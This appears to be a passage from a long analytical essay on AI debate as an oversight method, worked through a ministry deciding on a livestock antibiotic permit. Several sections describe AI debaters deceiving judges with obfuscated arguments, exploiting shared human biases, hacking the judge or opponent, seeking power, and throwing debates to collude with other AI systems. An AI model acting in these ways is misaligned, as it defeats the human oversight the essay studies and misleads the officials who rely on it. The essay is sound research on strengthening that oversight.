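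The problem is worse in a debate, because the ministry sees only the policies that the model has chosen to recommend. If the model honestly drops any policy in which it notices a serious danger, the harmful policies it still recommends come from the 20 percent of cases where it missed the danger, and three quarters of those lie in the blind spot. A copy of the model acting as its opponent would find the danger in only about 24 percent of these policies, compared with 80 percent for an opponent whose mistakes were unrelated to the model's.

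A ministry could therefore use both a copy of the recommending model, which is well placed to catch deceit, and a model with different training, which is more likely to catch an honest oversight. Using a different model brings back the problem of unequal ability that Irving describes, although a weaker opponent can still win if it knows about the chemical relative. Companies may train their models on much of the same text, so researchers would need to measure how much different training separates two models' mistakes.

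Greater ability would reduce the number of dangers that both copies miss, though it would not obviously help with obfuscated arguments.

### Judges who make the same mistake

In August 2026, at the alignment research conference ILIAD III, Irving spent ninety minutes on stage with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Irving was by then chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution. According to *Transcript*, by the forum user gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky opened by claiming that current human institutions cannot align AI systems far more capable than people, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky described their argument about debate the following month in an essay, *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), which is one participant's account and was written to make his own point.

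Yudkowsky pressed Irving on what happens when human judges accept bad steps in an argument "in a statistically correlated way". Most methods for getting reliable answers from unreliable people depend on their errors cancelling out. Suppose each official has a 40 percent chance of accepting the false reassurance about veterinary drugs. A majority of eleven officials will accept it only 25 percent of the time, and a larger panel will accept it less often still. But if the reassurance appeals to a common prejudice and each official has a 60 percent chance of accepting it, the majority will be wrong 75 percent of the time, and adding officials will make that error more likely.

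A debater that tries to win makes the problem harder because it can choose what to argue about. The officials may judge most arguments well, but a dishonest defender will look for a subject on which they tend to make the same mistake, and it needs to find only one.

Yudkowsky then said that debate would plainly not lead to correct answers if all the judges decided by flipping a coin. He asked what property judges need that coins lack, other than judgements free of systematic bias. By Yudkowsky's account, Irving said that it was a good question and that he might need to get back to him.

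The essay explains why Yudkowsky treats this as decisive rather than as a technical detail. He recalls an inventor who claimed to have designed a spaceship drive that produced thrust without pushing anything backwards, and defended it by describing an elaborate arrangement of moving weights. Every part of the machine conserved momentum, so the whole machine had to as well, however complicated it was. A serious inventor would have named the one part that did not conserve momentum. Yudkowsky wants supporters of debate to likewise name the step that turns shared human error into a reliable verdict.

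A commenter on the essay identified a weak point in the comparison. Demanding to know which step breaks a rule makes sense only if someone can state the rule. Physics has a law of conservation of momentum, but nobody has proved a comparable law for human error. The prime-counting game is a counterexample to the simplest version of such a law. A judge might be badly biased about how many primes there are below a billion and still reach the right verdict, because the debate moves the decision from that question to a multiplication, which the judge can do reliably.

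This suggests a possible answer to the question about coins. The judge can start out biased, as long as further explanation would correct the bias. Demski assumed this about the judge in his delivery route example, but it isn't true of a coin, which no explanation can correct. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this only moves the difficulty, since someone must still show that explanations correct people's biases, including on the subjects where their prejudices are strongest. Whether they would do so for the permit depends on which question the dispute ends on. Officials are unlikely to share a prejudice about a laboratory result, but they may well share one about whether a future government will fund new drugs.

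Irving concedes much of this in his forum comments. He describes debate as a shortcut through a much larger process that would follow every branch of the argument instead of only the one the debaters choose. In his view, debate is safe if the larger process would be safe even with small errors in it, and if training produces debaters that behave as that process would. Systematic human bias can make the first condition fail. He calls this a big issue and hopes that better rules can make debate resistant to some kinds of systematic error. He worries, for example, that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Officials who have announced a popular policy may feel the same way about it.

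Yudkowsky also argues from history that scientists came to rely on experiments because communities of scholars could not tell who had the better argument, even when one of them was right. His recent example is an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation whose standard estimate at the time was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. He says every prize went to an essay arguing for a later date or a lower risk, even though someone had already given the correct reasons to expect an earlier date.

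The contest is weak evidence about AI debate, because nobody was assigned to give the judges a point-by-point rebuttal of each entry, and an estimate of even odds by 2050 already allowed for a much earlier date. The historical argument is harder to dismiss for long-run harms. In ordinary science, an experiment eventually settles who was right, but when a harm takes thirty years to appear, the only full experiment may be to grant the permit and wait.

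Another commenter on *Cat-Belling Problems* defends debate by arguing that if people can't judge arguments well, the problem affects every way of making a decision, not just debate. Human researchers also disagree, and somebody has to decide between them. This gives the ministry a good reason to prefer a recommendation that has faced an opponent over one that hasn't, but no reason to think that the recommendation is safe.

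### Debaters that stop playing the game

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had earlier raised an objection that would apply even with excellent judges. If the debaters try to win by planning ahead and considering every available means, they will probably think of ways to win outside the debate, such as hacking the judge or the other debater. He doubted that debaters that don't plan this way would be capable enough to do anything decisive about the dangers of AI.

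Byrnes soon admitted that these were not the only two possibilities, since an AI system might try hard to win while respecting the spirit of the rules. He still thought it more likely than not that the simplest form of debate training would produce a system with destructive aims. The reward attaches value to some aspect of winning and does not directly encourage or discourage seizing power. A capable system would therefore judge power by its usefulness, and more power would probably help it win more often.

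Shah saw no reason to think the destructive outcome was the most likely one. He argued that people pursue goals intelligently without considering every possible means, and that AI systems might become very capable by searching more efficiently through a narrow range of plans. He put the danger in his own optimistic scenario, which he was not proposing as a plan, at perhaps 30 percent and called the figure unstable. Shah and his opponent disagreed about how often such training would go wrong, but neither thought that a debate's rules could guarantee good behaviour from the debaters.

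Yudkowsky mentions that AI systems might sacrifice themselves for one another, in which case an opponent might lose a debate on purpose. Zero-sum scoring prevents this only if each debater cares about nothing except its own score in that debate. The ministry could not tell from the transcript that the opponent had lost deliberately.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) find in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine what else the judge comes to believe, because a debater can often choose among several winning arguments. The officials might rightly refuse the permit but come away with a distorted view of the next permit.

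### How the weaknesses multiply

Even when all the debaters keep to the rules, the ministry approved 27 percent of harmful recommendations in the earlier calculation, where three of the conditions each held nine times in ten. Suppose instead that a decisive counter-argument exists for 95 percent of harmful recommendations. The opponent finds 80 percent of these objections and has room to present 80 percent of the ones it finds, and the officials accept 85 percent of the ones it presents. The share of harmful recommendations that the ministry rejects is then

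0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52

The other 48 percent survive. Multiplying the probabilities does not require the conditions to be independent, because each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage.

| Improvement | Harmful recommendations rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| A decisive counter-argument always exists | 54% |
| The officials always accept it | 61% |
| The opponent always finds it | 65% |
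| The debate is always long enough to present it | 65% |
| The opponent always finds it and can always present it | 81% |

With these figures, the ministry should work first on its opponent and on the length of its debates, because the weakest stages offer the largest gains. Raising an 80 percent stage by five percentage points adds 3.2 points to the rejection rate, compared with 2.7 for the 95 percent stage. If decisive counter-arguments exist as often as they do now, each of the other three stages would have to work about 98 percent of the time for the ministry to reject 90 percent of harmful recommendations.

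Raising the word limit is probably the easiest improvement to make, but it can make officials less likely to accept the objections they hear. Suppose that doubling the limit lets the opponent present 95 percent of the objections it finds. If the officials have trouble following longer debates and accept only 75 percent of what they hear, the rejection rate rises from 52 to just 54 percent. If they accept fewer than about 72 percent, the rate falls below 52 percent.

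A stronger opponent may help less than expected for a similar reason. The objections that a weak opponent misses are likely to be complicated ones, which are also hard to explain. Suppose a stronger opponent finds 90 percent of the objections instead of 80, but can fit only 40 percent of the additional ones into the debate, and the officials accept half of those. The rejection rate then rises by about two percentage points, while the simple multiplication would give more than six.

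The shared blind spot has the largest effect. If the recommendation was an honest mistake and the opponent is a copy of the model that made it, the chance of finding the objection falls from 80 to about 24 percent, using the earlier figures. The ministry would then reject only 15 percent of its harmful recommendations. With an equally able opponent whose mistakes were unrelated, it would again reject 52 percent, a bigger gain than any in the table.

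## The case that a long-run cost can be alleged against any policy

An opponent that fails to find the chemical relative can still try to win by telling the officials that routine antibiotics will change how the country farms, that nobody can trace all the effects of such a change, and that one of them could be catastrophic over the next century. The defender can't disprove any of this, but the same argument applies equally well to refusing the permit, building a railway or raising the school leaving age.

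A warning like this is a general long-run objection, because it applies equally to the alternatives, including doing nothing. The objection about the chemical relative is specific to the permit, since it gives a reason to expect more untreatable infections with the permit than without it. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the ministry grants the permit, q the probability if it refuses, and L the size of the loss. The warning then counts against the permit by

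(p − q) × L

When an objection is general, p equals q, so the result is zero however large L is. But an opponent can leave out q and make L enormous by warning of the end of civilisation rather than a decade of poor hospital care.

Training could make this worse. By the earlier figures, an opponent that looks for specific objections defeats 52 percent of harmful recommendations and should defeat very few good ones. If a general objection wins 80 percent of debates whatever the policy, an opponent rewarded for winning will learn to rely on it and will have little reason to study which drugs are related.

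A capable defender can point out that refusing the permit also has effects nobody can trace. Officials who accept this will dismiss the general objection and go back to the chemistry. However, they may not accept it, because the question "Should the ministry approve the permit?" makes refusal look like the absence of a decision. After fifty debates, they might also give this reply automatically whenever anyone warns about the distant future, even when the warning is specific and true.

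### What a general objection does to a filter

Suppose a ministry receives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are harmful. Specific objections defeat 5 of the harmful ones and 5 of the 90 good ones. The opponent then adds a general objection that defeats any recommendation, good or harmful, 80 percent of the time.

| Stage | Harmful policies left | Good policies left | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
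| Before any debate | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After specific objections | 5 | 85 | 5.6% |
| After the general objection too | 1 | 17 | 5.6% |

The ministry now approves one harmful policy instead of five, but it has lost another 68 good ones. An endorsed recommendation is therefore just as likely to be harmful as before. Discarding four out of every five recommendations at random would have had the same result.

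An objection lowers the harmful share only if harmful policies survive it less often than good ones do. The odds that an endorsed policy is harmful are

(odds before) × (survival rate of harmful policies) / (survival rate of good policies)

Specific objections let through 50 percent of the harmful policies and about 94 percent of the good ones, so they reduce the odds that a remaining policy is harmful from 1:9 to about 1:17. The general objection lets through 20 percent of each, so the odds stay at 1:9.

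As long as gains and losses simply add up, a general objection never justifies rejecting some policies and keeping others, even if a harmful policy does far more damage than a good policy does good. The objection removes 17 good policies for every harmful one, so it is worthwhile if the damage is more than 17 times the benefit. But the 18 policies that remain are in the same proportion, so the ministry should then reject those too and stop asking for advice. If the damage is less than 17 times the benefit, the ministry should keep all 90.

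Ignoring every long-run warning also does harm. Suppose that of the five harmful and five good policies the ministry rejected, it rejected three of each because of objections about the distant future. If officials ignore such objections, they approve three more harmful policies, all of which do their damage late. They then approve 8 harmful and 88 good policies in total, and the harmful share rises from 5.6 to 8.3 percent.

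### Why nobody can rule out a distant catastrophe

The general objection would be easy to dismiss if the effects of an act faded with time. Philosophers discuss whether they do in debates about cluelessness, the worry that we have no idea whether an act will do more good than harm in the long run. James Lenman raised this worry in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences.

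MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out Lenman's argument. Some acts affect which people come to exist, and these acts usually have massive effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most important moral decisions are of this kind, and a very large number of apparently trivial acts help to cause such acts. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

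Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both then walk home slightly later and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child it is. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of helping the old lady. A livestock permit changes the working day of thousands of people, so it will have the same kind of effect on a much larger scale.

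Greaves rejects two arguments that such effects don't matter. The first is that they shrink like ripples on a pond, but the number of people affected grows with each generation. The second is that the good and bad effects cancel out, but they do so only partly. In a random walk where each effect is equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the average imbalance grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that one act will turn out better than another once all their effects are included.

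Greaves argues that this matters much less for decisions, even though it seems to concede the opponent's whole case. A person choosing between two acts can compare their expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Helping the old lady might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every such story there is an equally plausible one in which the dictator comes to power because nobody helped her. The two stories should be given equal probability, so together they add nothing to the case for or against helping.

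Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule can give contradictory probabilities. For example, we might know only that the book someone is about to take from a shelf has a cover of a single colour. If we divide the possibilities into red and not red, the probability of red is one half. If we list ten possible colours, including red, it is one tenth.

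Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted rule. Researchers commonly begin with an assumption of the same kind when they interpret a medical trial, and anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for taking their doctor's advice. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restrictions, but thinks the rule clearly works for the paired stories about the old lady.

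The ministry can dismiss the general objection whether Greaves or Lenman is right. If Greaves is right, p equals q. If Lenman is right, the officials may have no basis for saying that p equals q, but they also have none for saying that p is larger, which an opponent needs if it wants them to refuse the permit. An Effective Altruism Forum essay that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, similarly argues that enormous stakes we cannot see do not change ordinary judgements of expected value.

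### Distant effects that don't cancel

Greaves distinguishes simple cases, like the old lady's, from complex ones, in which there are real reasons to expect one option to have better distant effects, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Its evaluators count the deaths it prevents among young children. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it.

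The case that the world has too many people relies on different evidence from the case that it has too few, so the fact that neither is conclusive is no reason to give them equal probability. Greaves says that large government decisions have this structure too, such as going to war or raising taxes to pay for schools or hospitals.

The livestock permit could easily become a complex case. Granting it might improve poor families' diets by making meat cheaper, but it might also lead farmers to clear more land for animal feed. Refusing it might preserve useful drugs but move production to countries with looser rules. An opponent that raises one of these points is making a specific objection, and replying that everything has unknown effects does not answer it.

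Greaves considers three rules for a decision-maker that has several probability estimates and no good reason to choose between them. For example, on one estimate, granting the permit might leave people 10 units better off than refusing it, and on another, 20 units worse off.

| Rule | Verdict on the permit and on refusal |
|---|---|
| An option is permitted unless another does better on every estimate | Both permitted |
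| An option is permitted only if no other does better on any estimate | Neither permitted |
| An option's status is settled only where the estimates agree about it | No definite answer for either |

A judge who follows the top rule will endorse any policy with one respectable estimate in its favour, but one who follows the middle rule will uphold an objection to every option. Greaves finds the last rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, though the officials can't use it to decide what to sign. She is tentative about all of this, and points out that people choose careers and have children under the same kind of uncertainty without feeling paralysed.

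Other philosophers disagree about how far the problem extends. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is worse than she believes. Burch-Brown is more optimistic. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), she argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when nobody can trace the consequences of a single act. A ministry could apply this by checking how earlier decisions to use up an effective medicine turned out, but it would have less evidence about an unprecedented policy.

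### Why playing safe does not settle it

Officials who can't weigh a policy's distant effects might simply try to avoid risk, but Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this gives them no guidance. He attacks a strict version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility.

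Sunstein objects that inaction carries possible risks too, so the strict precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting in each of the following cases. Long testing of new medicines protects people from unsafe drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal, which contributes to global warming. In 2001 the United States was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water systems and lead people to dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

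It would also forbid both options in the livestock case. Granting the permit may breed resistant bacteria, while refusing it may make meat too expensive for some families or leave sick animals that infect people.

Sunstein argues that many people find the principle helpful, even though it forbids everything, because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losing something more than they like gaining something of equal value, and they often overlook a rule's side effects while concentrating on the danger it addresses. They also tend to neglect how unlikely a frightening outcome is. An opponent in a debate could exploit all of these habits by describing patients dying of infections that doctors can now cure, and leaving the officials to think of more expensive meat as merely a missed opportunity.

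Debate has an advantage here over a single adviser because the defender gains by describing the risks of refusal, though the officials may still give those risks less weight.

Sunstein's argument also applies only to the strict version of the principle, because the paralysis he describes depends on that version's very low standard of evidence. He accepts weaker versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. If the officials demand reasonable evidence of every risk, the chemical relative may meet the standard while the fear about family diets does not, in which case precaution favours refusal. Sunstein supports his claim that inaction usually carries comparable dangers with many examples, but it may be false for some policies.

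### Rules that might keep the specific warnings

Comparing options is the most direct way to deal with a general objection. The debaters could compare the full permit with refusal and with a narrower permit that excludes any drug with a close chemical relative used in hospitals. The warning about untraceable effects applies to all three options, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. The concern about chemical relatives applies only to the full permit, and the narrower one might keep most of the increase in growth.

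This rule would exclude a true warning about a danger that all the listed options share. Suppose all three options keep the animals in crowded sheds, which will eventually produce a new human disease. The opponent has no reason to mention this danger, because it would not help one option against another. The ministry can reduce this problem by letting the opponent add an option of its own, such as smaller herds. The danger then becomes a specific objection to the other three.

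A related rule would require the opponent to explain why the danger is greater under this policy than under the alternatives. Greaves's paired stories suggest a test that officials could apply without knowing any biology. They would swap the options in the story and ask whether it was still as plausible. "Approving the permit will set off a chain of events that ends in disaster" is just as plausible with "refusing" in place of "approving", so it fails as an objection. The claim that feeding animals a drug breeds bacteria resistant to it becomes absurd when the options are swapped, so it counts as an objection.

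An opponent could still pass the test by inventing a specific story. It could claim that cheaper meat will increase demand for animal feed, which will lead farmers to clear forest, which will expose people to a dangerous virus. Officials could ask for a probability at each step. A story with five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, has a probability of about 3 percent. The test would also exclude some true warnings. If hospitals near farms that use low doses have more failed treatments and nobody knows why, an opponent that must explain the cause cannot use the figures. It would be better to accept either evidence of a difference or an explanation of one.

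The ministry could also decide who has to prove what. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein notes that the effect of such a rule depends on what that person has to show. If the defender must prove that the permit will never contribute to a catastrophe, the general objection always succeeds, which is a failure of completeness. Requiring the opponent to prove that the harm will happen defeats the general objection, but it also defeats a warning that hospitals may have no replacement drug in thirty years.

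A shared burden of proof works better in the livestock case. The opponent must produce some evidence that two of the drugs are related, and the defender must then show that resistance to one does not bring resistance to the other. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so weak evidence might justify research and stronger evidence public warnings or controls. The officials could order the laboratory test as soon as they learned that the drugs were similar in structure, without yet refusing the permit. This approach would still miss dangers for which nobody has any evidence, which are especially likely with new substances.

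The remaining rule is to ignore any catastrophe below a certain probability, such as 5 percent. Its effect depends on when the officials apply it. In the earlier example with three necessary conditions, they first thought there was a 0.1 percent chance that the permit was harmful, then raised this to 10 percent after hearing two facts. A 5 percent threshold would therefore exclude the objection at the start of the debate and admit it at the end. A defender could also get a danger excluded by dividing it into smaller ones. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a probability of 4 percent, each falls below the threshold, but the chance that at least one happens is 34 percent.

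A threshold on probability alone also ignores the size of the loss. Sunstein says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The officials could instead set the threshold on expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, which is one in his example. But an opponent could then claim a one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people, which is eight expected deaths. Officials can't check a probability that small, so they would again have to ask why refusing the permit would reduce it.

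The value of such rules depends on how many true warnings they block. In the example of 100 recommendations, if a rule requiring specific reasons cut the success rate of the general objection from 80 to 10 percent but also blocked one of the five specific objections that had defeated harmful policies, the ministry would approve an average of 5.4 harmful policies and 76.5 good ones. The harmful share of approved policies would rise slightly, to 6.6 percent. The ministry would approve about 60 more good policies than without the rule, and between four and five more harmful ones.

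### How well people settle disputes about distant risks

These rules can remove warnings that apply to every policy, but the officials still have to judge specific warnings about the distant future. No experiment has tested this with AI debaters and real policies, but researchers have watched well-informed people argue for months about distant dangers.

The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), it brought together specialists in threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants estimated the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,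 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence and adjusting their probabilities. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will find out for decades whether they were right. In support, they found that people strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a danger could in fact be small in the near future and large later.

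In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller, more intensive project. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The median time spent was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 hours for concerned participants. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100.

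| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small movement may not have come from the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. The participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

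The participants also tried to narrow their dispute, as debaters are supposed to do, by looking for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI systems would find dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The institute says such a small reduction is partly to be expected, because people would probably disagree less to begin with if one question could resolve most of their dispute.

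Much of the disagreement concerned how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. That would matter a lot in a debate about harm in thirty years, because the opponent may have no other kind of argument. Two panels of officials, one drawn from each group, could read the same transcript and reach opposite verdicts.

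These projects are imperfect tests of AI debate. The participants were trying to persuade each other, whereas debaters need to persuade only the judge, who may have no settled view. The institute also chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, which made agreement less likely. And since nobody knows the true risk, nobody can say which group should have changed its view.

Judges might eventually learn whom to believe from a longer record of predictions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback in this field is slow and that good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The first results from the tournament support their warning. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk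 forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6 percent. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. This gives some reason to doubt predictions of sudden harm, although the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes.

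The institute found no meaningful relationship between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk to humanity by 2100. A ministry therefore can't yet use debaters' accuracy about the near future to decide which one to trust about the distant future. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which suggests that officials should rely on a group's estimate, rather than a single debater's, of how resistance will spread.

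People seem to change their minds more readily when they can run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports on scholars who had done joint research with someone who held a rival theory. About 34 percent described some change in belief, 24 percent none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. These are the scholars' own accounts, and few had abandoned their original theory.

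The officials may not need to settle every dispute about the distant future before they act. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. If a narrower permit costs farmers little, officials who disagree widely about the future of medicine could still agree on it.

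## Whether better debate rules can deal with flaws that are hard to find

A liar loses the prime-counting game because its opponent knows the correct count for every part of the range. In other debates, a debater may know that a conclusion is wrong but not which step of the argument fails. The judge then hears a long, orderly argument from one side and only a general objection from the other.

### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

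*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this problem appeared when people debated physics questions. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but would struggle to solve the problem alone.

Dishonest debaters first used familiar tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning helped. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. In debates between people, a teammate who has read only the earlier part can answer instead. But dishonest debaters could still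 build obfuscated arguments, and no change to the rules stopped them.

To build one, a debater needs facts that neither side knows. Suppose the defender of the livestock permit has to support the false claim that the permit will harm no patient. It makes two claims:

- Resistant bacteria will stay on the farms.
- If resistant bacteria stay on the farms, the permit will harm no patient.

Together they imply that the permit is safe, so they can't both be true. In formal logic exactly one of them is false, because an "if" statement is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion doesn't. If the bacteria spread, the claim about farms is false, and if they stay, the "if" claim is false. An opponent that knows the permit is harmful, but not what the bacteria will do, can't tell the officials which claim to reject. The defender can then support each claim with two more, using another unknown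 fact. After ten rounds, exactly one of 1,024 claims is false. An official who picks one to check will almost certainly find it true.

If the officials distrusted every argument with this structure, they would reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano mapped less than half of an honest argument about one physics problem and already had about 30 claims. The two sides disagreed most about a final claim that one considered almost certain and the other gave a 96 percent probability. A judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano think that is probably too much to ask.

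Experts often know things that they can't prove step by step to a layperson. After a career of watching resistance spread, a microbiologist might be 90 percent sure that the permit will end badly, but that experience may not help her find the one false statement among 1,024 about farms and hospitals.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example in which a dishonest debater claims that a large non-prime number is prime. The debater divides the range below the number into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show the opponent that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so the opponent knows that one of these claims is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, which can be far too hard for any computer. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring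 is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little, but in most obfuscated arguments the honest debater has no such known difficulty to point to.

They conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. Such checks work when the argument is small enough to check thoroughly, or when it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either sort of argument. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, and they don't report how often the tactic succeeds. They also say the tactic is less clearly useful to a liar in free-form debate, where easier tricks are available.

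### Writing out every step

One remedy is to make the defender write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues require in doubly-efficient debate. The opponent predicts how a person would judge each step and objects to one that the person would reject. The officials then judge only the disputed step.

If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. For a million steps, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest strategy works on each individual question, whatever the other side does and however much computing power it has. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater needed unlimited computing power too. The newer result also allows for human judgements that vary by chance.

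Brown-Cohen and colleagues have laws and contracts in mind, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. With their method, a person would need to check only a fixed number of sentences in a contract, however long it is. They think some of the most important problems for safety are those in which an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will work. The livestock permit is a problem of this kind.

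The rule removes obfuscation because the defender cannot rely on anything unstated. It works only if the full argument exists and is short enough to write out. A computer could easily produce 1,000 claims about the permit, but if each rests on 1,000 more, and each of those on another 1,000, the argument has a billion parts. The microbiologist may have no full argument to write out, because she learned from patterns rather than reasoning in steps. The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately, which could be difficult for questions about medicine in thirty years.

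### Asking the opponent for probabilities

An opponent that can't find the flaw may still know roughly how likely each claim is to be false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) build debate rules around this idea in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, calling the defender the prover and the opponent the estimator.

1. The defender answers the question, and the opponent gives its own probability for the answer.
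2. The defender breaks the question into sub-claims that would settle it.
3. The opponent says how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
4. The defender picks a sub-claim and says whether the opponent's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The two repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

If the defender correctly says whether the opponent's probability was too high or too low, it earns more the further that probability was from the truth. In the earlier rounds, before anyone has checked the truth, the rules compare the opponent's old probability with the one its new estimates imply.

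Suppose the defender offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The opponent gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The sub-claim the defender picks is probably true, so the opponent's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the defender gains little. If the defender hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point. A defender that can't find its own flaw therefore can't benefit from it, and if neither side can locate an error, the opponent wins.

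An opponent could abuse these rules by doubting everything, so a good argument has to withstand some doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize this requirement as stability. Suppose each sub-claim's answer may change with probability at most ε, and these changes may be correlated in any way. A breakdown is ρ-stable if the overall verdict then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is small, slight doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the verdict.

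Only the completeness guarantee requires stability. An honest defender wins against any opponent if it knows the answer to every sub-claim and has a stable decomposition. Under the soundness guarantee, if the defender lies, some opponent with comparable computing power can keep the defender's rewards low, even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated. The rules therefore reject a true conclusion if the defender knows only fragile arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their rules provide no way to distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones.

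Soundness holds on average over many questions, so a defender could still win when defending a particular harmful permit. The result also depends on the defender committing to a strategy first and the opponent then finding the best reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable opponent exists, but the procedure in their proof needs the true answers and so can't be run. They recommend updating the opponent several times during training for each update to the defender, in the hope that the opponent will learn a good reply.

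The assumptions must hold for almost every question. With ρ = 4 and three levels of sub-claims, guaranteeing that the defender answers 95 percent of questions correctly requires its decompositions to be solvable and stable on all but about one question in 25,600. Each round must also have few sub-claims, because the opponent has to consider every combination of answers. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and each additional sub-claim doubles that number.

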